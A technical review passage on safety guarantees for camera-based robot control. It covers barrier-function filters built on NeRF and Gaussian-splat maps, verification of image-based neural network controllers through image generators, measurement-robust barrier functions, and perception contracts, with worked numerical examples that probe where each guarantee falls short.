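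In the sign convention used here, the barrier function h is the smallest depth in the image minus a required clearance d_c, much like the hand-written part of h in LOCUS. The colours help to build the NeRF, but h does not depend on them. Unlike shifting the points of the last scan, as LOCUS does, rendering can show surfaces that were captured in an earlier image but are missing from the current one.

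In the tests, the robot started about 2.5 m from a wall in a digital copy of a real room, and the operator commanded it to drive straight at the wall at 1 m/s. The filter made ten decisions a second, with d_c = 10 cm and α = 0.5. A full-speed step covers 10 cm, so the inequality should allow such steps until the gap is 30 cm. Consistent with this, the filter first intervened when the robot was within 25 cm of the wall and then brought it to a smooth stop. When Tong and colleagues set d_c to 10, 50 and 90 cm, the smallest gap in each test closely matched the setting.

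They compared the filter with NeRF-Navigation, which plans whole trajectories through a NeRF and treats density as a sign of obstacles. NeRF-Navigation began to intervene more than a metre from the wall, hit the wall anyway, and needed over 80 seconds per decision. The new filter took 0.01 seconds to approve a safe proposal and 0.095 seconds to check ten alternatives on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, which is just fast enough.

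Tong and colleagues also tried a barrier function based on the NeRF's density at the robot's position, but density was a poor guide to where the walls were. With two of the three thresholds they tried, the robot reached the wall without the filter intervening, and with the third the filter found no safe action. A plot showed that the density was not especially high near the walls. A NeRF can evidently render usable depth images even when the density at a single point is weak evidence of whether that point is solid.

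These tests used one wall, with five runs per setting. The method does not guarantee that any of the ten random actions will be safe. For robots that cannot stop at once, the barrier function also subtracts β times the speed, with β = 1 second in the tests. At 20 m/s, this term subtracts 20 m, but the car in the first section needs 25 m to stop. If the car brakes at 8 m/s², the term covers its stopping distance only at speeds up to 16 m/s.

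Tong and colleagues also acknowledge that their theory does not account for errors in the NeRF. Suppose the rendered depths are 15 cm too long and the robot is 10 cm from the wall, so that h = 0. Another 10 cm step would end in a collision, but the gap in the rendered image would be 15 cm, so h would be 5 cm and the filter would allow the step. As with predicted lidar scans, a margin in the inequality could prevent this, but it would have to cover the largest possible depth error, which is unknown.

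### Measuring distances in a map of ellipsoids

*A Control Barrier Function for Safe Navigation with Online Gaussian Splatting Maps* (Chen, Swann and colleagues, 2024) describes SAFER-Splat, a safety filter that works without a predicted image. It uses Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a large collection of coloured, partly transparent ellipsoids. A program starts from a sparse set of points and adjusts the ellipsoids until the rendered views match the camera's pictures. The result is still a model of what the camera sees, but it contains explicit shapes, so the filter can measure the robot's distance from each one.

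For a spherical robot of radius r at position p, the barrier function for ellipsoid i is

hᵢ(p) = Dᵢ(p)² − (r + ε)²,

where Dᵢ is the distance from the robot's centre to the ellipsoid and ε is a safety buffer. If the centre is inside the ellipsoid, the squared distance counts as negative. Finding the nearest point on an ellipsoid comes down to one equation with a single solution, which a graphics processor can solve by repeated halving for many ellipsoids at once. The filter then discards the constraints that cannot affect the answer and solves a quadratic program for the smallest change to the pilot's command.

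Chen and colleagues prove that this program always has a solution for a robot whose acceleration the controller can set directly. The acceleration −(α + β)v, where v is the velocity and α and β are the two rates in the barrier condition, satisfies the constraints for all the ellipsoids at once. But the proof sets no limit on acceleration. At 5 m/s with α + β = 4 per second, this solution requires 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity.

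The theorem also assumes only that the robot starts at a safe position, but its starting speed matters too. If both rates are 1 per second, the inequality guarantees that h stays positive only if h initially falls by no more than its own value per second. A drone that starts close to a wall and flies at it too fast can satisfy the inequality until it crashes.

SAFER-Splat handled hundreds of thousands of ellipsoids 15 times a second while the map was still being built. Chen and colleagues report that in simulation it was 20 to 50 times faster than competing NeRF methods, as well as safer and less cautious. They also tested it on a real drone that built its map from onboard sensors. A human pilot tried to crash the drone into obstacles but could not.

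The drone test is better evidence than a simulated wall, but the designer still has to guess the margin for map errors. Chen and colleagues say that ε and the size of the ellipsoids should reflect the uncertainty in the map and in the robot's position, and leave the choice to domain knowledge. They describe the ellipsoid that holds 99% of each Gaussian as the minimum geometry of the map, but use the one-standard-deviation ellipsoid in their own work. The choice matters a lot, because if the standard deviation is 2 cm in some direction, the one-standard-deviation ellipsoid extends 2 cm from its centre and the 99% ellipsoid extends 6.7 cm.

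Later work uses the same kind of map but adds goals beyond safety. For instance, *Splat-CBF* (2026) uses barrier functions to choose camera views that are both safe and informative.

### The price of a map

LOCUS worked in previously unseen rooms. A NeRF or splat map describes a single place, so a robot that relies on one cannot predict what its camera will see in a new building.

Chen and colleagues point out that the method of Tong and colleagues needs a map trained in advance, because the mapping program is too slow to build one from scratch as the robot moves. SAFER-Splat maps fast enough to do this, but its map contains only what the camera has already seen. A region that no image has covered has no ellipsoids in it, so every hᵢ can be large there, exactly as in empty space. A drone can therefore satisfy all its constraints while flying backwards into a shelf it hasn't seen. Tong and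 colleagues exclude such blind spots from their definition of safety and suggest adding cameras, although each extra camera means more images to render per decision. Treating unseen space as occupied, as described earlier for lidar, would restore the guarantee but would keep the robot out of places it hasn't yet seen.

A map is also out of date after furniture moves, until new images correct it. Some barrier functions do not have this problem because they use the point cloud from a depth camera or lidar directly instead of a map. According to Chen and colleagues, these can avoid only the obstacles currently in view, which excludes a table the robot has just turned away from.

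### An image generator in place of the camera

A proof about a fixed controller has to cover whole regions of states, which rendering one image at a time cannot do. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) replaces the camera with a second neural network that produces an image from the state. Joining this network to the controller gives a single network that maps states to actions. The verification programs described in the previous section can handle the combined network because it has few inputs.

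The example is an aircraft that taxis down a runway at 5 m/s, guided by a camera on its wing. The state consists of the distance p from the centreline and the heading error θ. The controller shrinks each picture to 8 by 16 grey pixels, estimates p and θ from it, and sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ.

Katz and colleagues trained the image generator on 10,000 flight-simulator pictures, all from a 200-metre stretch of one runway. They used a generative adversarial network, in which a second network is trained to distinguish generated images from the simulator's, and the generator is trained to produce images that the second network misclassifies. Besides p and θ, the generator has two free inputs, usually called latent variables although no encoder produces them. These account for differences between pictures taken at the same p and θ, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in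 view. The joined network therefore has four inputs, whereas the controller alone had 128.

The proof divides the state space into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verification program bounds the steering angle over every state in the cell and every permitted value of the free inputs. The equations of motion then give all the cells the aircraft could occupy one step later. Katz and colleagues first mark every cell beyond the runway's edge, 10 m from the centre. They then mark every cell from which the aircraft could reach a marked one, and repeat this step until no new cells are marked. The unmarked cells form a safe set, because the controller can never steer the aircraft out of it.

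The result covers any position on the runway if the heading error is reasonably small. In the marked cells on the runway, the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outwards. A second calculation tracks the reachable set, which is all the states the aircraft could be in at a given time. If the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, this set shrinks within 16 seconds to a small region near the centreline and stays there.

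These proofs apply to generated images. To check how well those match the simulator's images, Katz and colleagues calculated the distance from each training image to the closest image the generator can produce. Changing one pixel from white to black counts as a distance of 1. The test showed that another generator had learned to draw only the gaps between the dashes. For the generator they used, the worst-matched training image differed from its closest generated image by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line.

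This is a sensible way to compare generators, but the proof does not use the distances. It covers a real picture only if that picture exactly matches a generated image. The test also used the training pictures, which a generator should match best. The generator drew odd artefacts near the limits of its free inputs, so Katz and colleagues restricted each input to between −0.8 and 0.8 for the proof, which keeps 64% of the original square. They report that this hardly affected the match. They left other weather and times of day for later work.

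*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025) joins a controller to the decoder of an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. The method divides the compressed space into regions that correspond to different actions and checks, for example, that the controller steers left for every image decoded from the left-turn region. It also retrains the autoencoder on images with altered brightness, rotation and motion blur. The method does not include the vehicle's motion, so it can prove that the controller turns left but not that it turns left early enough.

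### One image for each state

Image generators take free inputs that vary the pictures they produce. Nobody knows which values of these inputs correspond to real scenes, so the verifier has to allow a wide range of them at every step, which makes the proofs loose. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore removes these inputs. Its "world model" is a network that turns a state into one 96 by 96 grey image, without an encoder or predicted latents.

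Geng and colleagues focus training on the parts of the image that affect the controller's actions. To find them, they cover one patch of the image at a time and record how much the controller's action changes. The training loss then gives more weight to errors in influential pixels. A second term in the loss penalises any difference between the controller's actions on the real image and on the generated one.

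They tested the model on a simulated car braking for a stopped vehicle and on three standard control problems, including CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole. For each box of starting states, a verifier computes the reachable set over 20 steps, then bounds the margin by which the system meets its requirement. The braking car must never hit the vehicle and must end up no more than 3.5 m behind it. The bounds on its margin were 0.48 m apart on average, compared with 1.83 m for a generator with free inputs. For CartPole, the new bounds were 69 times tighter.

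If the bounds include zero, the box is undecided and the verifier has to split it. Geng and colleagues distinguish two cases. Some boxes contain both safe and unsafe starting states, and the verifier splits these near the border between the two, as estimated from 1,000 quick simulations. In other boxes, every start has the same outcome but the bounds are too loose to show it. For these, the verifier tries halving the box along each variable, simulates one run from the centre of each half, and splits along the variable for which the controller's actions differ most between the two runs.

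This splitting rule finds variables that a single image does not show. In CartPole, for instance, the cart's speed hardly affects whether the pole stays up, but it changes where the cart appears in every later image. With this rule, the program left 8% of CartPole's starting region undecided after 800 seconds, compared with 22% when it halved every variable. The simulations only guide the splitting, so a wrong guess wastes time but does not make any result invalid.

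The braking car was much harder. After 800 seconds, 56% of its starting region was still undecided, although every other rule they tried did worse. They attributed 67 to 78% of the looseness, on average, to the image generator and controller, and the rest to the equations of motion.

The bounds here are tighter partly because they cover fewer images. A network that produces one image per state leaves out e, as the model of Murillo-González and Poveda did. The free inputs of Katz and colleagues were hard to interpret, but they did represent the position of the dashes. Geng and colleagues expect their model to struggle with cluttered backgrounds and large changes in lighting.

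Geng and colleagues state that their certificates hold only for the loop with the generated images. They compared runs of this loop and the real one from 20 starting states. The average difference was below 1% of each variable's range for the three standard problems and 4.45% for the braking car. If the car's distance ranges over 8 m, 4.45% is about 36 cm, so a proof that the car stops with 10 cm to spare would not be reassuring. A few runs can also differ by much more than the average. Geng and colleagues suggest a statistical bound on the deviation as the next step. An engineer could then subtract that bound from the proven margin.

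### Calculating the pixels from geometry

If the scene is simple enough, ĝ can be written as an explicit formula rather than learned. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) divides the scene into objects, each with its own picture and a mask showing which pixels it covers. It moves each picture according to the state, then stacks the pictures on a background to form the full image.

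One example is Acrobot, a pendulum with two linked arms. The picture of the first arm rotates by its angle θ₁. The picture of the second rotates by θ₂ and shifts to the end of the first arm, at (r cos θ₁, r sin θ₁), where r is the first arm's length. If r is 20 pixels, that point moves less than two pixels as θ₁ varies between 45° and 50°. Treating all 30,000 colour values of a 100 by 100 image as independent would ignore these constraints.

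The method bounds each pixel from above and below by linear functions of the rotation angles and shifts. Take a pixel on the edge of a black arm in front of a white background. If the arm covers between 20% and 60% of that pixel over the range of angles, the pixel's brightness is between 40% and 80%. Because the bounds depend on the angle, they also capture how pixels along one edge of the arm darken while those along the opposite edge brighten. A verification program carries these bounds through the stacking formula, the controller and the equations of motion to compute a box that must contain the next state. Repeating the process gives a box for each later step.

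Estornell and colleagues tested this with controllers whose only input is colour images, for Acrobot, CartPole and a single pendulum. At 100 by 100 pixels, bounding the possible images took 4 seconds for the pendulum, 17 for CartPole and 26 for Acrobot. The boxes remained useful for several steps and then widened, particularly for Acrobot's second arm. They also tended to be looser at higher resolution, though some of the difference may come from using a separately trained controller for each resolution.

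This guarantee has no gap of the kind that generators leave, provided the image really is a stack of moving pictures. That description suits these simulated environments but is rather a poor fit for a street, which has shadows, reflections and objects that change shape as the camera approaches. Estornell and colleagues accept that real scenes would need a further guarantee to connect them with the simulation. An earlier method they cite, NNLander-VeriF, derives image constraints directly from a range of camera positions, but it handles only a rotation combined with a shift of the view. Geng and colleagues similarly find that geometric bounds work well in structured settings such as runways and marked lanes but work poorly elsewhere.

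### Putting the gap into the theorem, and the theorem into training

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, make the coverage of the real camera an explicit assumption. For every state s and every condition of the surroundings ω, some value z of the generator's free inputs must satisfy

‖g(s, ω) − ĝ(s, z)‖ ≤ ε.

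The verifier then considers every image within ε of any generated one. Under the assumption, this includes every real image, so if no K-step run of the model reaches an unsafe state, no real K-step run does either. The distances that Katz and colleagues measured but left out of their proof would be used here as ε. Including these extra images takes more computation, because every pixel can vary a little, which restores some of the variation that the generator had removed.

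Checking a whole region of starting states this way is expensive, so Ma and colleagues check a random sample of N starts. For each one, the verifier has to cover all values of z. If a share q of the sample passes, then with confidence 1 − δ the probability that a new start from the same distribution is safe for K steps is at least

q − √(ln(2/δ) / (2N)).

The guarantee is "semi-probabilistic" because it is probabilistic over starting states but worst-case over surroundings. With N = 2,000, as in the paper's tests, and 95% confidence, the square-root term is 3.0%, so the formula guarantees only 97% even if every start passes. The simpler rule from the previous section, 3/N when there are no failures, would give 99.85% for the same result.

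They then use the verifier to train the controller, starting with a network that imitates a conventional controller. In each round, the verifier bounds how far the vehicle could drift from the centre of its lane over K steps, and the training loss penalises wide bounds. The bounds are differentiable, so the program can calculate how each weight in the controller affects them. A second loss term keeps the controller close to the original one so it still drives well. The program also keeps a list of the starting states that are hardest to verify, samples them more often, and increases K in stages.

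Ma and colleagues tested this on a simulated taxiing aircraft, on lane following in a driving simulator, and on a real one-tenth-scale car in a model city. The new controllers collected about as much reward as those from three other safe-learning methods and had a considerably higher guaranteed probability of staying in the lane over the horizons tested. The images were again greyscale and only 8 by 16 pixels.

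The weak point is ε, which Ma and colleagues do not measure. They say that the assumption requires enough training data and a sufficiently rich generator, but no finite set of pictures could establish it, because it covers every state in all surroundings. For the model city, they adapted the generator from the driving simulator using 400 hand-labelled pictures. If those pictures never showed a patch of glare on the track, for example, the generator may be unable to produce one. Neither the proof nor the training would then cover glare, because the list of difficult cases can include only those that the generator can produce.

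## Bounds on the error of a learned vision module

The camera models in the previous section have to reproduce whole images, and the strongest theorem about them depends on a pixel error that nobody measured. A modular design avoids predicting images by using a vision module to turn each image into an estimate x̂ of the state x. Engineers look for a limit ε on the size of the perception error x̂ − x, and the certificate has to hold at every state within ε of the estimate. The error is in physical units such as metres, so engineers can measure it by comparing the estimate with the reading from a more accurate sensor.

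### The braking car with uncertain readings

Suppose the vision module reports a gap of 30 m and a speed of 20 m/s, with errors of at most 2 m and 1 m/s. In the worst case, the car is 28 m from the stopped vehicle and moving at 21 m/s. It then needs 21²/16 = 27.56 m to stop, so h is 0.44 m instead of 5 m. The speed error reduces the margin by 2.56 m and the gap error reduces it by 2 m.

A safety filter must now find an action that satisfies the barrier inequality at every state the car could be in. With α = 0.9, the inequality allows the worst-case h to fall by only about 4 cm in the next step, so the car must brake at about 7.8 m/s², whereas 6.0 m/s² was enough with exact readings. If the speed error could reach 1.2 m/s, the worst-case h would be slightly negative, and even full braking would not be proven safe.

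For this car, the worst case is always the shortest possible gap at the highest possible speed. In a system with more variables, the worst case can be anywhere in the set of possible states and can depend on the action. A filter that checked every state in the set would have infinitely many constraints at each step.

### One inequality at the estimate

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, replace all these constraints with one stricter inequality at the estimate. They work in continuous time, with dynamics in which the action enters linearly. The rate of change of h is then r₀(x) + r₁(x)u, where r₀ is the part that doesn't depend on the action and r₁ is the effect of each unit of action. The barrier condition is

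B(x, u) = r₀(x) + r₁(x)u + c·h(x) ≥ 0.

The filter can compute B(x̂, u), but safety depends on B(x, u). The derivation bounds the difference between them with Lipschitz constants, which limit how much a function can change per unit of distance. If L₀, L₁ and L_h are the constants for r₀, r₁ and h, then

|B(x̂, u) − B(x, u)| ≤ (L₀ + c·L_h + L₁‖u‖) ‖x̂ − x‖.

The last factor is at most ε. The true condition B(x, u) ≥ 0 therefore holds whenever

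r₀(x̂) + r₁(x̂)u + c·h(x̂) ≥ ε(L₀ + c·L_h + L₁‖u‖).

A measurement-robust barrier function is a function h for which some action always satisfies this tighter inequality, with equality excluded in the formal definition. The margin on the right grows with the size of the action, because an error in the state estimate also makes the effect of the action uncertain. This dependence on the action's size turns the filter's quadratic program into a second-order cone program, which is still convex and quick to solve.

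The car shows how much caution this adds. If u is the braking b, then r₀ = −v and r₁ = v/8, so L₀ = 1 and L₁ = 1/8. At speeds up to 21 m/s, L_h is about 2.81. The combined error is √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.24, and c = 1 per second roughly matches α = 0.9. The condition becomes

−20 + 2.5b + 5 ≥ 2.24 × (1 + 2.81 + b/8),

which requires braking at about 10.6 m/s². The car can manage only 8, so the filter finds no permitted action, although 7.8 m/s² would have been safe in every possible state. Under full braking, the stricter inequality holds only if the estimated gap is at least 35.8 m. Checking the worst state directly would allow 29.6 m. The Lipschitz version loses these 6 m because it assumes that each term is wrong by the largest amount and in the worst direction at the same time.

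Dean and colleagues also derive the largest error that the method can tolerate. A suitable action exists if

ε < max{ ‖r₁(x̂)‖/L₁, (r₀(x̂) + c·h(x̂))/(L₀ + c·L_h) }.

The first term applies when the action's effect is large compared with the uncertainty about it, so that a stronger action always helps. The second applies when the system would be safe enough without any action. For the car at 20 m/s, the first term is 20, well above the error of 2.24, but this doesn't establish that the error is tolerable, because the formula places no limit on the action and real brakes have one.

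The theorem also requires the controller's action to change gradually as its inputs change. Dean and colleagues prove this property only for a relaxed version of the filter, which can violate the safety inequality but is penalized for doing so. They acknowledge that this version does not necessarily enforce safety.

### Where the bound comes from

The theorem needs a bound at each state the machine visits, whereas machine learning research, as Dean and colleagues point out, tends to study average errors. They therefore use a simplified model in which the error at state x satisfies

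‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ Lγ + σ/√n(x),

where n(x) is the number of training states within distance γ of x.

The formula comes from a simple vision module that finds the training images most similar to the new one and averages their recorded states. Those states differ a little from the true one, which accounts for the Lγ term. Their labels are also noisy, and averaging n of them reduces the noise by a factor of √n. If Lγ is 0.1 m and σ is 1 m, the bound is 0.3 m with 25 training images nearby, 0.2 m with 100, and 0.15 m with 400. It cannot fall below 0.1 m unless γ shrinks, which leaves fewer images in each neighbourhood.

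Combining this formula with the largest tolerable error gives the number of images to collect around each state. The most images are needed where the barrier condition has the least room for error, so spreading them evenly would waste many. However, the supporting result holds with high probability only at one fixed measurement, and Dean and colleagues say that extending it to a whole region is not trivial.

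The robust filter was tested on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled machine that has to stay upright. In the first test, a constant 0.2 was subtracted from the measured pitch angle. A standard filter let the Segway leave its safe set, while the robust filter kept it inside. In the second test, a regression model estimated the Segway's position and pitch from the images of a fixed virtual camera. The model was trained on 800 images whose labels contained noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Again, only the robust filter kept the Segway in the safe set.

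The filter was set for errors of up to 0.2, but the largest error during its run was 0.201, so the theorem doesn't quite cover the run. Dean and colleagues also estimated the Lipschitz constants from the slopes between neighbouring points on a grid, which can miss a steeper slope in between. The test is good evidence that the margin helps, but it isn't a proof for this Segway.

Dean had earlier worked with Matni, Recht and Ye on perception-based control of linear systems, where the main safety concern is stability. With a linear controller, doubling every perception error in such a system doubles the deviation it causes, so one gain converts a bound on the error into a bound on the deviation. This simpler method does not work for the car, because its stopping distance is not proportional to its speed. The barrier version can handle that nonlinearity, but it needs the Lipschitz constants that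 made it so cautious above.

### Errors that grow with distance

A single error bound ε has to hold for the camera's worst view. If the module can be off by 2 m when the gap to the vehicle ahead is 30 m, a certificate with a fixed bound must also allow for a 2 m error when the gap is 3 m, so the car cannot park close behind that vehicle. If the error is at most a fifteenth of the gap, the bound is 2 m at 30 m but only 20 cm at 3 m.

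Conformal prediction can set a bound proportional to the gap if the score is the error divided by the gap. If the threshold for 95% coverage is 0.07, the bound is 2.1 m at a gap of 30 m and 0.21 m at 3 m. The 95% is an average over all the states in the data, so the error could exceed the bound much more than 5% of the time in fog if fog is rare.

Walia, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise*, replace the hard limit with a probability distribution. Their controller keeps a belief about the state, consisting of a mean and a covariance, and applies the barrier condition to the belief. For a limit on one quantity, such as a minimum gap, the belief barrier function is

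h_b = (mean margin) − κ × (standard deviation of the margin).

The factor κ is chosen so that h_b is the average margin over the worst fraction δ of cases, where δ is the accepted risk. For δ = 5%, κ is about 2.06, so a mean margin of 5 m with a standard deviation of 1 m gives h_b = 2.94 m. Walia and colleagues treat h_b ≥ 0 as equivalent to a probability of at least 95% that the limit holds. The condition is somewhat stricter than that, since a mean margin of 1.64 standard deviations would be enough for 95%.

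Walia and colleagues model noise that depends on the state by multiplying each reading by a random factor and adding ordinary noise. If the factor has a standard deviation of 5% and the additive noise has one of 0.2 m, the total standard deviation is about 1.5 m at a gap of 30 m and 0.25 m at 3 m. A modified Kalman filter, which combines the predicted state with each new reading, gives less weight to readings from far away. In simulations of a point moving along a line and a wheeled vehicle in a plane, they found the controller safer and less cautious than one that assumed constant noise.

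The measurement model here is a formula rather than a network that reads images, and a camera's errors may not average out. Averaging 100 independent readings reduces a random error of 1.5 m to 15 cm. But if water on the lens makes every reading 1.5 m too long, the average is off by the same amount, even as the filter's estimated uncertainty keeps shrinking. The belief can also jump when a reading arrives, like the state of a hybrid system, so h_b can instantly become negative. The framework limits the probability of such a jump but cannot rule it out.

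### Learned margins

Changing the margin instead of the error bound can also reduce caution. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) divides earlier robust filters into two groups. Some evaluate the barrier condition at the estimate and subtract a margin, as the filter of Dean and colleagues does. Others search for one action that works for every possible state.

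Both have trouble with obstacles. Rober and colleagues report that filters with a margin at the estimate tend to allow collisions as the error grows, and that a valid measurement-robust barrier function may be difficult or impossible to find, as happened with the car. Requiring one action for all possible states can prevent a robot from choosing which way to steer. Suppose a post appears 10 cm left of the robot's path, with an error of up to 30 cm. Steering right is best if the estimate is correct, but wrong if the post is actually on the right. No steering action works in both cases, so the robot can only slow down.

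Their first filter takes the worst case for one part of the condition only:

min over possible states s of [r₀(s) + c·h(s)] + r₁(x̂)u ≥ 0.

The filter evaluates the effect of the action at the estimate, so the robot in the example steers right. The true barrier condition can then fail only through the mismatch (r₁(x) − r₁(x̂))u, which arises here if the post is on the opposite side from the estimate. After choosing an action, the filter can calculate the most that this mismatch could subtract. It certifies the action if the inequality has at least that much slack.

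This check takes little computation, but it certifies less than it may seem to. A certified action satisfies the barrier condition at every possible state, so the indecisive filter would have allowed it too. The robot's extra freedom therefore comes from actions without a certificate. The split also does not help the car, because the filter combines a speed of 21 m/s in the first part with 20 m/s in the second. It therefore requires braking at 8.2 m/s², which is more than the brakes can deliver.

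The second filter, which has no formal guarantee, replaces the worst-case calculation with a network that computes a margin from the estimate and its error limits. The network first learns to imitate the first filter's margins. Training then continues in simulated runs with a constant estimation error, using a loss that penalises collisions, unnecessary changes to the proposed action, and large margins.

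Rober and colleagues report that both filters prevented collisions in simulations of a simple planar vehicle and a quadrotor with 12 state variables, while the other robust filters either allowed collisions or were too cautious. They also ran the learned filter on a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot, which crossed a field of obstacles despite position errors that made a robot with a standard filter collide. Those errors came from odometry, which estimates position by adding up the robot's own movements, so the test doesn't show how the filter handles errors from a vision network.

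### Planning towards better views

If the error depends on the state, a controller can also steer toward states where the error is small. *VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) plans the path and the feedback together so that the robot can take a detour for a better view.

The vision module turns each image into a short vector y. DINOv2, a large vision network pretrained on general images, extracts features, and a smaller network reduces them to y. Training pushes y to match Cx, a linear function of the state x whose coefficients C are also learned. It also favors a C that allows the state to be worked out from the values of Cx over several steps.

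The second part is a bound b(x) on the mismatch between y and Cx. Leeman and colleagues measure the mismatch rᵢ at many states xᵢ and fit a polynomial that lies above these values but is otherwise as low as possible:

minimise Σ b(xᵢ) + μ Σ ξᵢ, subject to b(xᵢ) ≥ rᵢ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0,

plus a small penalty on the size of the polynomial's coefficients. The terms ξᵢ allow some measurements to stick out above the curve at a price μ, so b may fail to bound even its own calibration data.

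The third part is system level synthesis, which gives the method its name. Optimising feedback gains directly is hard because the safety constraints are not convex in the gains. System level synthesis instead optimises how strongly each disturbance affects each later state. Near a planned path z, the deviation at step k is

xₖ − zₖ = Σⱼ ( Pₖⱼ σⱼ wⱼ + Qₖⱼ b(zⱼ) eⱼ ),

where P and Q are the response matrices, σ bounds the disturbances to the motion, and all entries of w and e lie between −1 and 1. Adding up the absolute values gives the largest possible deviation in any direction. The result is a tube around the path, and the planner keeps the whole tube clear of obstacles.

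Suppose an error in the reading at step 3 shifts the position at step 10 by 0.4 times its size. If the error bound at step 3 is 20 cm, that reading adds 8 cm to the tube at step 10, compared with 2 cm on a path where the bound is 5 cm. Because the bound b depends on the planned states, the optimiser can weigh this reduction against a longer route.

In a standard test called light-dark, a point robot starts at (0, 2) and must end within 15 cm of (0, 0) in each direction. The measurement error is at most 0.02(x − 2)², where x is the robot's horizontal position, so the bound is 8 cm on the direct route and zero on the line x = 2. The planner sends the robot to the right, where it can locate itself accurately, and then back to the goal.

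Leeman and colleagues compared the method with one that plans as if its readings were exact and another that seeks good views but does not tighten the constraints. The table gives the share of 750 simulated runs per task in which the system reached its goal without a collision.

| Task | Sensor | VISION-SLS | Readings treated as exact | Good views, no tightening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-dark | Error formula | 100% | 90.1% | 87.7% |
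| Car in a parking lot | Overhead colour camera | 98.5% | 93.5% | 48.1% |
| Quadrotor | Onboard colour camera | 100% | 100% | 29.5% |
| Humanoid backflip | Joint angles and body pose | 100% | 100% | 2% |

In the parking lot, a nearly opaque patch hid part of the scene from the camera. The planned path went around the patch, while the controller that took its readings as correct drove through it. On the quadrotor, seeking better views narrowed the tube but prevented no failures, because the simpler controller never failed either. The results are stronger evidence for tightening the constraints than for taking detours.

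The car broke a constraint in 1.6% of its runs. The theorem rules this out if its premises hold, but at least two of them were doubtful. The first is that b always covers the error. With 50 calibration points, it did so at 91.4% of 500 random test states, and with 500 or 1,500 points at 99%. If each of the 30 steps in a run had an independent 1% chance of an error larger than b, about a quarter of runs would include one, though most of these errors would do no harm. The second is that the tubes account for the error from treating the motion as linear near the path. The theorem includes this error, but the implementation leaves it out. Leeman and colleagues justify the omission by saying that the tubes still gave 100% constraint satisfaction, but the parking results fall slightly short of that.

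They also adapted the barrier filter of Tong and colleagues to the parking lot by replacing its scene model with a network that predicts the distance to the nearest obstacle. The adapted filter, which makes no allowance for errors in the predicted distance, succeeded in 65.5% of runs. Because the scene model was replaced, this result is only weak evidence about the original filter. In a separate comparison on a small racing car with lidar, VISION-SLS was safe in every run. Shuo Yang, Pappas, Mangharam and Lindemann had reported 93% for their 2023 method, which uses conformal prediction.

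In hardware tests, a TurtleBot 4 drove through an office using its onboard camera and a small network trained on 1,096 images taken in varying light. The robot stayed inside the tube and avoided the furniture in all three runs. Leeman and colleagues used a constant error bound of 0.05, which covered 99.8% of the errors along the path. Because better views could not lower this bound, the runs tested the tubes but not the detours a robot would take to get such views.

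### Perception contracts

An error bound applies the same kind of limit to every mistake, even though many mistakes are harmless. A perception contract can be more selective. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it as a map M that assigns to each state x a set M(x) of acceptable outputs. Let m(x, e) be the vision module's output at state x in surroundings e, let π be the controller, and let R be a safe set. The contract has two conditions:

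- Conformance: m(x, e) is in M(x) for every x in R and every e in a stated range of surroundings.
- Correctness: f(x, π(y)) is in R for every x in R and every output y in M(x).

Together, the two conditions imply safety in one step. If the machine is in R, the module's output is in M(x) by conformance, so the next state is in R by correctness. Correctness involves only the dynamics and the controller, so engineers can check it without a camera.

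Suppose the car never exceeds 20 m/s and its controller cruises if the estimated h is at least 5 m and otherwise brakes fully. One step of cruising reduces the true h by at most 2 m. If the true h is 2 m or more, either action is safe, so the contract can allow any output. If the true h is between 0 and 2 m, the car must brake, so the contract allows only estimates below 5 m. For example, at 20 m/s the module may report any gap when the true gap is 100 m, but when the true gap is 26 m, h is 1 m and the module may overestimate the gap by almost 4 m.

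Miao and colleagues describe earlier contracts for lane keeping, drone landing and formation flight. In the lane-keeping work, researchers built M from data and verified correctness with program analysis. They could test conformance only on examples, because conformance depends on the vision network and on everything that can change an image.

### Correcting the vision module at run time

M takes the true state as its input, but the true state isn't available while the car is moving. Miao and colleagues therefore invert the map. The set M⁻¹(y) contains every state for which the output y would be acceptable. The correction picks the riskiest state that is in both this set and R, and gives the controller the reading that a perfect sensor would return there. In the car example, the controller acts on the shortest gap consistent with y.

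The safety theorem requires conformance and also that any action safe at a riskier state is safe at a less risky one. The second premise is reasonable for braking but not for steering. A car near the left edge of its lane and one near the right edge can have the same risk score, but steering right is safe only for the first. For steering, the premise can hold only if the possible states all lie on the same side of the lane, or close enough to the middle that the same steering is safe for all of them.

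Miao and colleagues tested the correction in a driving simulator, where the car had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from a vehicle ahead. One network found that vehicle in the colour image, another found the lane markings, and a depth camera supplied distances. The 54 scenarios combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers.

The car was safe in all 54 scenarios when it had perfect readings, but in only 9, all in clear weather, when it used the vision networks. In the other 45, all with fog and rain, it hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane. The correction made 33 of these 45 safe, and the original 9 stayed safe. In those 33, the car took on average 2.8% longer to finish than with perfect readings, so it was not avoiding accidents simply by crawling or stopping.

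To learn M⁻¹, the team collected about 5,000 pairs of true states and outputs in 20 weather conditions. They trained a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random, and sampled it repeatedly to get a set of possible states for each output. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

Miao and colleagues examined the logs of the 12 scenarios that stayed unsafe and found true states outside the predicted set, which meant the conformance premise had failed. The controller acted on the riskiest state in the predicted set, so the true state could be worse than the one it acted on.

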